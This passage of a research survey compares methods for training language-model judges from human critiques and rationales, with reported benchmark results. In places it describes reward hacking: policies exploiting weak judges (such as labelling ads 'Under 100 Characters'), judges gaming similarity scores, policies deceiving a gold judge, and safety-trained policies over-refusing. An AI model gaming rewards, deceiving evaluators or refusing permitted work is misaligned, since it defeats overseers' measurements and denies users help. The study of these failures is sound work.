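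Zhang and colleagues trained the scoring layer on the given critiques so that it wouldn't learn from the judge's poor early attempts. In use, however, the layer reads the judge's own critiques, a mismatch that Ankner and colleagues removed. The comparison doesn't include a judge whose scoring layer was trained on its own critiques, so the effect of the mismatch is unknown here. Using human critiques at test time removes the mismatch, which may explain part of the jump from 67% to 87%. But those critiques are also better than the judge's, and they may reveal the annotator's ranking.

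The two teams also tried averaging scores over several sampled critiques. Ankner and colleagues found that this helped only on reasoning tasks, by at most 0.70 points. Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy, which they attribute to occasional bad critiques. A scoring layer trained only on good critiques would be especially vulnerable to bad ones.

Imitating human critiques also gave mixed results in a later experiment with text-only data. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained two generative judges on 12,000 critiques from HelpSteer3. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 62.9% to 61.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model and rose from 63.1% to 65.2% for the 12-billion-parameter one. Outcome-only training reached 65.9% and 67.4%, but it used 48,000 additional labeled pairs. The paper's own method, which rewards a judge for covering the points that people raised,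 did better than both imitation and outcome-only training.

### Explanations that fit known preferences

*RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) generated explanations for 80,000 pairs of computer-generated images labeled only with human preferences. For each pair, a teacher model with 32 billion parameters received the user's request, both images and the human preference, and wrote a critique justifying that preference. Each critique covered up to four aspects, such as visual quality and faithfulness to the request.

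The researchers treat the rationale z as a hidden cause of the verdict v. Let x be the request and images, q the teacher's distribution over rationales, and P the student, a judge with eight billion parameters. Then

log P(v|x) ≥ E[log P(v|x, z)] − KL(q(z|x, v)‖P(z|x)),

where E averages over rationales from the teacher. The right-hand side grows if the rationales predict the verdict well and if the student, without seeing the verdict, is likely to write the same rationales.

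Each term corresponds to a step in training. For the first term, the teacher rereads its rationale without the stated preference and tries to recover the verdict. About 72% of the rationales passed this test, although a rationale that reveals the verdict without justifying it would also pass. For the second term, the student learns to write the rationales that passed, without seeing the preference. The procedure only approximates the mathematics, because the bound concerns the student's predictions while the filter uses the teacher's.

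Training an image generator requires scores for single images, so the teacher also rates each image on its own, from 1 to 4 on each aspect, using the rationale for the pair as a hint. The student learns both tasks, and after training it can score an image from only the request and the image itself.

The student became more accurate than its teacher. On the image-editing part of GenAI-Bench, which tests agreement with human preferences, it scored 80.1%, against 76.3% for the teacher and 50.1% for the student before training. A student trained on ordinary judgments that the teacher wrote without seeing the human preference scored only 62.8%. Wang and colleagues credit the structured rationales for this difference, but the weaker student also lacked the human preferences, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rationales from the effect of the labels.

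The comparison between RationalRewards and EditReward-7B, a scalar reward model, is more informative. EditReward-7B scored 65.7% on the same test, while a RationalRewards judge built on a seven-billion-parameter model scored 75.7%. However, the two judges trained on different amounts of data and only one had a large teacher, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing reasons.

### Rewriting the answer

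A judge can also learn to produce text from ordinary comparisons, with no explanations. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, trained a model to read a prompt and an answer and write the preferred answer. The loss is

L = −log P(y_w|x, y_l) − log P(y_w|x, y_w).

The first term trains the model to turn a rejected answer into the chosen one, and the second trains it to leave a chosen answer unchanged. In the word-limit pair, the model would learn to write reply B after reading either reply. Zhou and colleagues call this "language feedback", but the text contains no reasons.

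To score a new answer, the judge writes its own version and compares the two. Each token in the answer gets +1 until the two versions first differ. From that point on, the judge predicts each token from the answer so far, and the token gets 0 if it matches the prediction and −1 if it doesn't. For example, if the first four tokens of a ten-token answer match and the judge predicts two of the remaining six, the answer gets four +1s, four −1s and two 0s. A good paraphrase can lose points just for using different words.

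The method did reduce the tendency of scalar rewards to lengthen summaries. In a set of dialogue summaries, 61% of the preferred summaries were the longer ones. Training a two-billion-parameter policy with a scalar reward model increased its average summary length from 147 to 162, while training with token scores increased it only to 149. GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 61% of the time with scalar rewards and 83% with token scores. GPT-4 had also labeled the training pairs, so these percentages measure agreement with GPT-4.

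The second side effect was that safety training on scalar rewards made policies refuse too often. The two-billion-parameter policy's helpfulness, as scored by a separate reward model, was −3.45 before training, −9.57 after training on scalar rewards and −4.14 after training on token scores. When the team summed the token scores into one number per answer, helpfulness fell to −9.16. For summaries, the summed scores worked nearly as well as the separate ones, with an average length of 145 and a win rate of 80%. So the new training target alone removed most of the length bias, but avoiding needless refusals depended on keeping a separate score for each token.

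## Rewarding a judge for giving the reasons humans gave

A generative judge can write a poor critique and still pick the better answer, because a guess between two answers is right half the time. Suppose a judge finds the real fault in 40% of pairs, always picks the right answer in those, and guesses in the rest. It reaches the right verdict in 70% of pairs, but three in seven of those correct verdicts are guesses. Outcome-only training rewards these guesses as much as well-founded verdicts, so it reinforces bad critiques along with good ones.

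A person's written rationale can help tell them apart. In 2026 several teams used rationales to build a process reward, which gives a judge credit for raising the points that annotators raised. Most of the human rationales came from HelpSteer3. Language models turned the rationales into lists of points and decided whether a judge's critique matched them.

### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

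*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges reached correct verdicts with flawed critiques on HelpSteer3 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each judge's critique with the human one. The critiques were flawed for 26.1% of the correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.6% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.2% of those from RM-R1, a judge with seven billion parameters. On mathematics problems, models almost never reached a right answer through an invalid solution, since a wrong method rarely produces the right number.

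A critique counts as "flawed" here if it has too little in common with the human one, so a good reason that the annotator didn't mention also counts as a flaw. To test the measure, the team labeled 49 critiques by hand as sound or unsound. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right label 91.8% of the time when it compared a critique's main points with those of the human critique, and 73.5% when it couldn't see the human critique. For the cheaper GPT-5 mini, the figures were 85.7% and 49.0%. Each example is worth about two percentage points, but the gaps are large enough to show that a person's notes make a critique much easier to check, even for a strong model.

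*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a different standard. Gemini 3 Pro merged the HelpSteer3 annotators' reviews into one reference rationale for each pair, then checked whether a judge's critique covered the decisive points. By this measure, 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts had the wrong reasons, less than half the earlier figure, compared with 59.0% for RRM-32B, a specialized judge. These percentages are more useful for comparing judges under one standard than as absolute error rates. The comparison may also favor Gemini 2.5 Pro, because another Gemini model wrote the references.

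The advertisement request with the 100-character limit is an example of a right verdict with the wrong reasons. GPT-5 condensed the annotators' notes into four points: reply A breaks the limit, never names the product, "Tips", and uses hashtags, while reply B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Wang, Liu and colleagues gave both replies to two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini. Both models chose B, as the annotators had.

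o3-mini preferred B because it labeled its ads "Under 100 Characters", used emoji and separated the options clearly. It matched none of the four human points, and it accepted the label without checking the length of either reply. o3 compared the lengths with the limit, noticed the missing name and saw that B had left out the idea of playing in advance, so it matched three of the four. A policy trained against a judge like o3-mini could raise its reward by writing "Under 100 Characters" above ads of any length.

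### A bonus for the annotator's main points

RM-NLHF, the method of Wang, Wang and colleagues, adds a bonus to the usual reward for a correct verdict. GPT-5 mini picks out the main points of the human critique h and the judge's critique c, ignores minor remarks, and counts the points they share. Two points match only if they make the same claim about the same answer. Precision is the share of the judge's points that the annotator also made, and recall is the share of the annotator's points that the judge made. The similarity combines them:

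S(h, c) = 2 · precision · recall/(precision + recall).

The reward for one evaluation is then

- −1 if the output has the wrong format,
- 0 if the verdict is wrong,
- 1 if the verdict is right and S is 0.5 or less,
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and S is above 0.5,

where λ is between 0 and 1.

For the word-limit pair, the annotator's one main point is that A breaks the limit. If a judge makes this point and adds that B is friendlier, precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and S is 0.67, which earns the bonus. If the judge adds two extra points instead of one, S falls to exactly 0.5 and it gets no bonus. A judge that only praises B for being short also gets no bonus but keeps the reward of 1 for the verdict.

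The bonus is especially useful when every evaluation in a GRPO group reaches the right verdict, because without it the rewards would all be equal and the judge would learn nothing from the group. If two of four such evaluations earn the bonus, their relative rewards are 1 and those of the other two are −1, whatever the value of λ.

Most preference data has no human critiques. Adding the bonus where critiques exist and rewarding only the verdict elsewhere did worse than outcome-only training throughout. The team attributes this to conflicting reward signals, since a good critique gets a bonus on some pairs but not on others.

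RM-NLHF instead trains a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the two answers and the judge's critique. MetaRM learns on pairs with human critiques by minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and the true reward. On a pair without a human critique, a correct verdict earns

1 + max(0, M − 1),

where M is the prediction. A prediction of 1.3 adds 0.3, and a prediction of 0.8 adds nothing. A wrong verdict still earns 0.

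As the judge trains, its critiques become less like those MetaRM learned from. The team therefore updates MetaRM at every step, using the judge's latest critiques of pairs that also have human critiques. The table shows average accuracy across seven tests of judges for two starting models. Each model was trained partly on pairs without human critiques.

| Reward where human critiques were missing | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
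|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5 | 61.7 |
| Verdict and fixed MetaRM | 54.9 | 62.7 |
| Verdict and updated MetaRM | 55.5 | 63.6 |

When human critiques were available for half of HelpSteer3, the updated MetaRM did about as well as human critiques for all of it.

The main experiments used 36,255 HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques and about 128,000 pairs from other sources without critiques. The seven-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.6% accuracy without the process reward and 63.4% with it. The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%. The extra reward calculations made each training step 26% longer.

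The judge's effect on a policy was larger. The team trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter policy, one with the RM-NLHF judge and one with an outcome-only judge. These judges only compare answers, so the team ranked the policy's answers to each prompt in a double-elimination tournament and based each answer's reward on its final rank. Four language models then compared the two policies on Arena-Hard 2.0. All four favored the policy trained with RM-NLHF, by an average of 52.3% to 39.4%. Its answers were also shorter, so a preference for long answers doesn't explain the result.

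The judges also differed when they chose among finished answers. On HumanEval+, a programming test, the policy alone solved 77.1% of problems. Letting the outcome-only judge pick the best of eight programs reduced this to 75.0%, while the RM-NLHF judge raised it to 86.0%. The gap between the two judges was much smaller on mathematics (66.0% against 67.6%).

### Matching reasons one by one

Wang, Liu and colleagues compare individual reasons instead of whole critiques. They took 250 examples from each of four parts of HelpSteer3 (general requests, programming, science and requests in various languages). GPT-5 split the annotators' notes into separate points, keeping specific criticisms and dropping vague, repeated or conflicting remarks. Each example has 4.4 points on average. The judge lists its own reasons in order of importance before it gives a verdict, and another language model, MetaJudge,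 scores how fully each one expresses a human reason.

Let s_ij be the score, from 0 to 1, for human reason i and the judge's reason j. Each reason may appear in only one match, which stops a single broad complaint from earning credit for several specific ones. The total is the best that any such matching π can achieve:

S_total = max over π of Σ s_ij.

Rationale consistency is S_total divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over all examples. On the advertisement request, o3-mini would score 0 and o3 would score 0.75.

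The team tested 19 models, allowing each the same number of reasons per example. The best had a consistency of only about 0.4. o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. The choice of MetaJudge hardly affected the scores, which were nearly identical with two very different models.

A score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without a human comparison. Each list pools the notes of several annotators, so even one careful annotator would probably miss some of the points. A fairer target than 1 would be the share of one annotator's points that another also raises. The lists also leave out praise, so a judge gets no credit for naming a strength that decided an annotator's choice.

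For training, the team uses average precision, which also rewards the judge for listing matched reasons first:

AP = (1/n) Σ P_k · M_k.

Here n is the number of human reasons, M_k is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches a human reason and 0 otherwise, and P_k is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match. Suppose humans gave four reasons and the judge lists five, of which the first, second and fourth match. Then AP is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/4, or 0.69. If the three matches come last instead, AP is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4, or 0.36.

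The final reward multiplies AP by V, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. This is stricter than the RM-NLHF bonus. *R-Align* is similarly strict and gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is right and the critique covers the decisive points of the reference.

| Evaluation | Outcome-only | RM-NLHF | Rationale consistency and R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
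| Right verdict, no matching reasons | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right verdict, all reasons match | 1 | 1 + λ | up to 1 |

The strict rule removes the reward for verdicts that are right by luck. But a judge that gives a good reason the annotators overlooked gets no more reward than one that picks the wrong answer.

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained some judges on HelpSteer3 with this reward and others with outcome-only rewards, keeping everything else the same. The table shows accuracy on JudgeBench, which has hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can disregard differences in style.

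| Judge | JudgeBench, outcome-only | JudgeBench, with reasons | RM-Bench, outcome-only | RM-Bench, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 70.0 | 79.1 | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75.7 | 82.0 | 84.9 | 87.1 |

For the larger judge, accuracy on JudgeBench's programming questions rose from 76.2% to 95.2%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed at 82.1%.

The team then used each version of the larger judge to train a policy. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0, the policy scored 62.0% with the outcome-only judge and 69.1% with the judge that had learned from reasons, a clear difference given margins of error of about two points either way. On the hard prompts, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping margins. The team suspects that creative-writing requests gain more because they often contain constraints, such as word limits and required elements, that a careless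 judge doesn't check.

Outcome-only training also made the judge's reasons worse. On the HelpSteer3 examples, rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1% as the judge shifted toward vague and stylistic reasons, while training with the combined reward raised it to 37.2%. On a separate creative-writing set, with reasons from different annotators, consistency fell from 23.9% to 16.8% under outcome-only training and rose only to 25.3% with the combined reward. The combined reward therefore mostly prevented a decline on this second set, and much of the gain on HelpSteer3 may come from learning what its annotators tend to mention.

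### Reasons and trained policies in R-Align

Lai and colleagues found a similar decline in one of two models. On HelpSteer3, outcome-only training raised the share of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts that had the wrong reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%, while R-Align lowered it to 29.2%. Outcome-only training left Qwen3-8B's share almost unchanged. A policy trained with the R-Align version of the 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.7% on eight tests, compared with 59.4% for one trained with the outcome-only version.

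Gemini 3 Pro wrote all of R-Align's reference rationales. It drew on human reviews only for HelpSteer3 and worked from the label alone for the other datasets. Some of R-Align's gains may therefore come from learning to reason like Gemini.

Their strongest argument for checking reasons compares two judges with nearly equal accuracy. On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B picked the right answer 74.1% of the time and RRM-32B 74.7%, but RRM-32B gave wrong reasons far more often. Rewards rose for policies trained with either judge. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed, a clear case of over-optimization.

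Lai and colleagues also compare a larger set of judges. On HelpSteer3, the share of all verdicts that are right for the right reasons has a correlation of 0.95 with the performance of the resulting policies, while plain accuracy has a correlation of only 0.37. But RRM-32B strongly affects both figures. For the six other judges, the paper's results give correlations of 0.90 and 0.81, so accuracy predicts policy performance nearly as well as the stricter measure.

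### Why the verdict still has to count

When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a judge only for its reasons, it began to give verdicts that contradicted them. The advertisement request shows how this can happen. A judge that lists three faults in A and one in B earns full marks for its reasons whichever reply it then picks, because the reward doesn't depend on the choice. Multiplying the reward for reasons by V makes it depend on the choice as well.

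RM-NLHF ran a milder test, rewarding the judge for matching human reasons even when its verdict was wrong. Average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, and the similarity to human critiques stopped improving late in training. The drop is small, perhaps because wrong verdicts seldom come with good critiques, so the change added little reward.

The team also tried relying on MetaRM's prediction alone for pairs without human critiques, ignoring their known labels. The Qwen judge did slightly better than with the combined reward (55.8% against 55.5%), but the Llama judge fell from 63.6% to 61.4%. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, the Llama judge's accuracy dropped from 52.0% to 35.6%. A label is a crude signal, but it doesn't depend on another model's guess about the quality of a critique. (Judges also found ways to game the similarity score itself.)

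### A checklist for each pair

RM-NLHF and rationale consistency both reduce the comparison with a human critique to one number. Li, Wang and colleagues designed *EnGRICH* (October 2026) to keep more of the critique's content. One component reads a prompt and two answers and writes a checklist of one to five points that a good critique should make. For the word-limit pair, one point might be "Response A exceeds the 60-word limit." A second component, the verifier, reads the judge's critique and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. It would mark this point as matched if the critique said "A runs over the limit", missing if it said only "B is more concise", and incorrect if it said "both replies respect the limit".

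Both components start from the same base model as the judge. Qwen3.7-Max, a larger model, prepared their training data by turning the 12,000 HelpSteer3 critiques into checklists and supplying the correct marks for the verifier. The judge doesn't need either component after training.

Let m be the number of matched points, u the number missing and e the number incorrect. Precision is m/(m + e) and recall is m/(m + u + e). Combining them as before gives

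Keypoint-F1 = 2m/(2m + u + 2e).

With m = 3, u = 1 and e = 1, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and Keypoint-F1 is 6/9, or 0.67. If the judge had left out the incorrect claim, that point would count as missing and the score would rise to 6/8, or 0.75, so the formula penalizes an incorrect claim more than an omission. Unlike the similarity in RM-NLHF, it doesn't penalize remarks that aren't on the checklist, so a judge can add weak points to a critique without losing any reward.

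The reward for a correct verdict is 1 + λ · Keypoint-F1, with λ = 0.5, which gives 1.33 in this example. A wrong verdict gets 0, as in RM-NLHF.

EnGRICH also uses the checklist when all eight evaluations of a pair reach the wrong verdict and so earn the same reward of 0. The judge receives one of these failed evaluations together with the checklist and the verifier's marks, but not the correct verdict, and writes a new evaluation. If the new verdict is right, the revision replaces the failed evaluation. If the revision earns 1.33, for example, the group mean becomes 0.17, so the revision gets a relative reward of about 1.17 and the other seven get −0.17. The judge then learns to produce the revision from the prompt and answers alone, which is a form of distillation.

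The checklist writer also keeps learning during this stage, including on 48,000 pairs that have only a label. Its reward is the average of

log σ(q_i − q_j)

over pairs of critiques in which critique i should outrank critique j. Here q_i and q_j are their Keypoint-F1 scores under the new checklist. Where only a label exists, critiques with the right verdict should outrank those with the wrong one. A checklist that gives a right-verdict critique 0.8 and a wrong-verdict critique 0.2 earns −0.44, and one that reverses the scores earns −1.04.

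Like C2's test for helpful rubrics, this reward can favor a point about length just because length predicts the label. Training on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques provides some protection, because on those pairs the new checklist must also rank critiques with the same verdict in the same order as a checklist derived from the human critique.

### A comparison on equal terms

Li, Wang and colleagues retrained the earlier methods with their own starting models and data, so the results can be compared directly. The table's first two columns show the judges' average accuracy on seven tests. The last three show how a four-billion-parameter policy performed after training with each version of the Gemma judge. The AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates are length-corrected, and the creative-writing scores come from Arena-Hard 2.0.

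| Training | Qwen3-4B judge | Gemma3-12B judge | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 65.9 | 67.4 | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Rationale consistency | 65.9 | 66.6 | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

EnGRICH did best in every column, but the two earlier methods barely differed from outcome-only training. This contradicts the original reports. On RM-Bench, which both studies used, rationale consistency had beaten outcome-only training by 2.2 and 3.1 points. In the new runs, it trailed outcome-only training by 0.2 points with Qwen and 1.4 with Gemma. The seven-point gain in creative writing also disappeared, although the policy and the judge were different this time.

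The comparison isn't quite fair to rationale consistency. The method needs a human critique for every pair, so it used only the 12,000 pairs that had one, while outcome-only training used all 60,000. It reached about the same accuracy with a fifth of the data, which might count in its favor. Testing this would require training an outcome-only judge on the same 12,000 pairs.

RM-NLHF used all 60,000 pairs, so a shortage of labels can't explain its result. The original judges trained for much longer, on about 307,000 pairs counting repeats, with three times as many human critiques. They also started from models that reason at length before answering, while the Qwen judge here had that mode switched off. RM-NLHF may need those conditions. Its benefit may also always have been small, since the original gain in average accuracy was under two points. And each team has more reason to tune its own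 method than a competitor's, which applies to EnGRICH's lead as much as to the earlier ones.

The experiments that remove parts of EnGRICH give a better idea of where its lead comes from. These averages cover the same seven tests.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.2 | 70.3 |
| No revision of failed evaluations | 68.3 | 69.3 |
| No reward for Keypoint-F1 | 66.9 | 68.2 |
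| Verdict reward only on pairs without human critiques | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| Checklist writer frozen after learning from human critiques | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 65.9 | 67.4 |

Freezing the checklist writer lowers EnGRICH's accuracy to roughly that of outcome-only training. Using the checklist only on pairs with human critiques lowers it nearly as much, although the Qwen judge still scores 1.3 points higher than with outcome-only training. So the 12,000 human critiques did little for accuracy on their own. Most of the gain came from adapting what the checklist writer had learned from them to the much larger set of labeled pairs.

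The process reward had a clearer effect on the critiques themselves. The team used GPT-5.5 to compare the Gemma judge's critiques with human ones and found that the judge gave the wrong reasons for 17.1% of its correct verdicts with the full method, compared with 25.8% without the Keypoint-F1 reward. Even with the full method, its critiques overlapped little with the human ones, with an average F1 of 19% on a point-by-point comparison.

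The team also varied the number of human critiques from none to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 labels. Accuracy and critique quality rose with the number of critiques. This is the most direct evidence that the critiques contribute something the labels don't. However, Qwen3.7-Max had converted each critique into training examples for the checklist writer and the verifier. With no human critiques, both components started without these examples, so the experiment removed the larger model's help along with the annotators' reasons. A fairer control would give both components checklists that Qwen3.7-Max wrote from the answers and the label alone.

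## Experiments that compare explanations with scalar targets

The feedback-conditional policy roughly matched GRPO, and EnGRICH beat outcome-only training in controlled runs, but neither experiment included a judge that had learned only to output a score. A direct test would give two judges the same expert's opinions of the same answers, include the expert's reasons for only one judge, and then train a policy against each. Ye and Benton (2026) ran an experiment close to this one in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*.

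### An expert, a weaker judge and a policy

Ye and Benton study tasks that an expert can judge well, but only a limited number of times. In one setting, Qwen3-8B writes 1,000-word short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 acts as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads a proposal for AI alignment research and writes a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, and Claude Opus 4.5 acts as the expert. The expert writes a detailed critique, considers what score the work deserves, and gives one from 0 to 100.

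Because the expert can't score every answer during training, a second copy of the policy's starting model acts as the judge. The policy trains against this weaker judge for a few hundred steps. The expert then comments on a sample of the policy's latest answers, the judge learns from the comments, and training resumes.

Ye and Benton measure success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (J − J₀)/(J_max − J₀).

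J is the expert's average score for the trained policy's answers, and J₀ is the average for the untrained policy's. J_max is the average for a policy trained directly on the expert's scores, using up to about 100,000 answers. This training raised the average by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. A method that raised the story average by 31 points would recover about 80% of the gap between J₀ and J_max.

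The policy that defines J_max never receives a critique. Scores are evidently enough for the policy when the expert can score every answer, so the experiment tests what a weaker judge needs to produce good scores itself.

### Feedback in the prompt or in the weights

The table shows how much of the gap each method recovered. It also gives the reduction in expert gradings compared with direct training, where the paper reports it.

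| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker judge with the expert's instructions, no feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics in the judge's prompt | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on full grading text, less data | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on full grading text, more data | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |
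| Distilling the feedback without scores | about 80% | not reported |
| Scalar judge trained on scores alone | over-optimized within 200 steps in every round | not reported |

The expert model wrote each rubric by reading ten answers with its own gradings and the weaker judge's, then turning the differences into instructions. For stories, Ye and Benton generated 20 rubrics at a time and kept the three that agreed best with the expert on 800 other answers. They used most of the roughly 3,000 expert gradings to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimization, so the judge received little of the expert's writing.

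Nearly all the improvement from rubrics came in the first round. After that, new instructions couldn't correct the ways the policy had learned to exploit the judge. For research plans, rubrics did slightly worse than the weaker judge without feedback, so the 35% in that column isn't evidence that the feedback helped.

Fine-tuning the judge to reproduce the expert's whole grading text, including the critique, the deliberation and the score, worked much better. For stories, 20,000 gradings at the start and 10,000 more per round recovered the whole gap, while 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more per round recovered about 80%. For research plans, the smaller amounts recovered the whole gap. Fine-tuning on too few gradings made the Qwen judge agree less with the expert than it had before training, so this method needs thousands of them.

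Fresh feedback also mattered. Ye and Benton trained new policies from the beginning against the story judges from successive rounds. Judges from the second and third rounds led to full recovery, but the first judge, which had learned only from the untrained policy's answers, did not.

Ye and Benton's most relevant result for human feedback comes from a form of distillation. The weaker judge read a story together with the expert's critique and wrote its own grading. They discarded gradings that mentioned the critique, then trained the judge to produce the rest from the story alone. This worked as well as imitating the full grading text with the same amount of data, even when the judge never saw the expert's score. A human editor could therefore comment on stories without having to rate them out of 100. However, a detailed critique reveals much of what the expert thinks of a story, so the judge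 still had some information about quality.

### The judge that learned only from scores

For the scalar comparison, Ye and Benton added an output layer to Qwen3-8B and trained the model to predict the expert's scores. This judge received 20,000 gradings, then 10,000 per round. The judge that learned from critiques without scores received less than a sixth as much data but still recovered about 80% of the gap.

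A simple approximation helps to explain the failure. Suppose each update changes an answer's probability in proportion to its relative reward from the weaker judge, A_judge. The expert's average score then changes by about

ΔJ ≈ η · E[R_expert · A_judge],

where η is the step size and R_expert is the expert's score. If the expert gives two answers 70 and 50, and the weaker judge gives them relative rewards of +1 and −1, the average product is +10 and the policy improves. If the weaker judge ranks them the other way round, the average is −10 and the policy gets worse.

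Ye and Benton tracked the correlation between the two models' relative rewards as training went on. Each refresh raised the scalar judge's correlation sharply, but it collapsed again within a few hundred steps. The correlation lasted much longer for the judge trained on full text. Right after a refresh, the scalar judge looked sound, so a test on a fixed set of answers could easily have missed the problem. (The approximation itself is too optimistic. It mostly predicted improvement even while the expert's scores were falling, perhaps because a policy can suddenly start writing incoherent or overlong answers.)

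The refresh schedule may have made the scalar judge look worse. The fine-tuning experiments with Qwen refreshed the judge every 500 to 800 steps, which is far too seldom for a judge that fails within 200 steps. Ye and Benton don't report how much of the gap shorter rounds would have closed.

The larger problem is that the scalar judge differs from the others in two ways. It doesn't learn from the expert's critiques, and it scores a story without writing anything first, while the other judges can note a plot hole or a cliché before they choose a number. The missing control is a judge that reasons in its own words but trains only on the expert's scores, for example with a reward for coming close to them. If that judge also failed quickly, the critiques themselves would explain the other judges' advantage. The untrained judge reasoned first and still recovered only 8% of the gap for stories,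 so reasoning alone is not enough, but reasoning combined with training on scores might be.

The reverse control would be a judge that learns to predict the expert's critiques but gives its scores directly. Nayak and colleagues' robot reward model was roughly like this, since it learned to predict ticked reasons as well as preferences.

Ye and Benton's study has other limits. It used a language model, Opus 4.1, as the expert, covered only two tasks, and ran each method once or twice. It included the scalar judge only in the story setting. Opus 4.1 also graded the final policies, so a policy that learned to get higher grades without writing better stories would still count as a success.

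### Reasoning without the expert's reasons

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran an experiment close to the missing control. A gold judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, graded about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict the grades. One group learned to output only the grade. A second group first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, then trained with GRPO, which rewarded grades close to the gold judge's. A third group trained only with GRPO, so these models wrote their own reasoning and learned only from the grades.

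The table shows how well some of these judges agreed with the gold judge (100 is perfect agreement) and what happened to the policies trained against them.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, grade only | 87.8 | fell after early gains |
| 14B, grade only, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | over-optimized in the same way |
| 4B, own reasoning | 85.1 | over-optimized in the same way |
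| 4B, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, own reasoning | 86.0 | over-optimized in the same way |
| 8B, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | kept rising |

The two 4B judges make the best comparison because both reasoned before grading and their agreement with the gold judge differed by less than a point. Only the one that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning kept the policy's scores rising, which suggests that the scalar judge in Ye and Benton's experiment would have failed even if it could have reasoned first. But the policies earned their high scores with text that deceived the gold judge, so a judge that learns an expert's reasoning may just copy the expert more closely, including the expert's mistakes.

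Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the reasoning. They had the gold judge reason briefly, moderately or at length, and kept only the shorter examples that led to the same grade as the long ones. The resulting 8B judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Policies over-optimized most severely against the judge with the shortest reasoning, while those trained against the judge with the longest reasoning got the highest gold scores on average. Since the grades were the same, the benefit came either from what the longer explanations contained or from the extra computation at scoring time, but the experiment doesn't show which.

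Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested the effect of reasoning in judges that saw no explanations. They trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two stories. Some judges named the better story immediately, and others reasoned first. All the training labels came from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge that had learned from Reddit votes.

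The judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size, but the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight pairings when used for training. With each policy at its best, the average lead was 126 points on the Elo scale, a rating system based on pairwise wins. The 95% interval for the lead excluded zero in five of the eight pairings. Extra training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful for training policies. A 4B reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of itself with 82.3%.

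These results may depend on the gold judge, which also answers without reasoning and may share the immediate-answer judges' preferences. When another model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred the story from the policy trained with an immediate-answer judge in only 42. The judges' training also differed, since the immediate-answer judges imitated the labels and the reasoning judges learned through GRPO. Neither kind of judge had a scalar output layer. Still, the study does not support the idea that reasoning alone makes a judge harder to exploit.

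Another result from Raychev and colleagues seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' findings. Training a 4B judge to imitate reasoning from the larger Qwen3-32B raised its accuracy only from 60.0% to 64.7%, while GRPO on the labels alone reached 83.2%. The source of the reasoning probably explains the difference. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the same model wrote the reasoning and gave the grades, whereas Raychev and colleagues' labels came from a separately trained judge that writes no reasoning, so the imitated text didn't explain them. Rationales that a language model invents for a human's choices may have the same weakness.

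### Human justifications against plain labels

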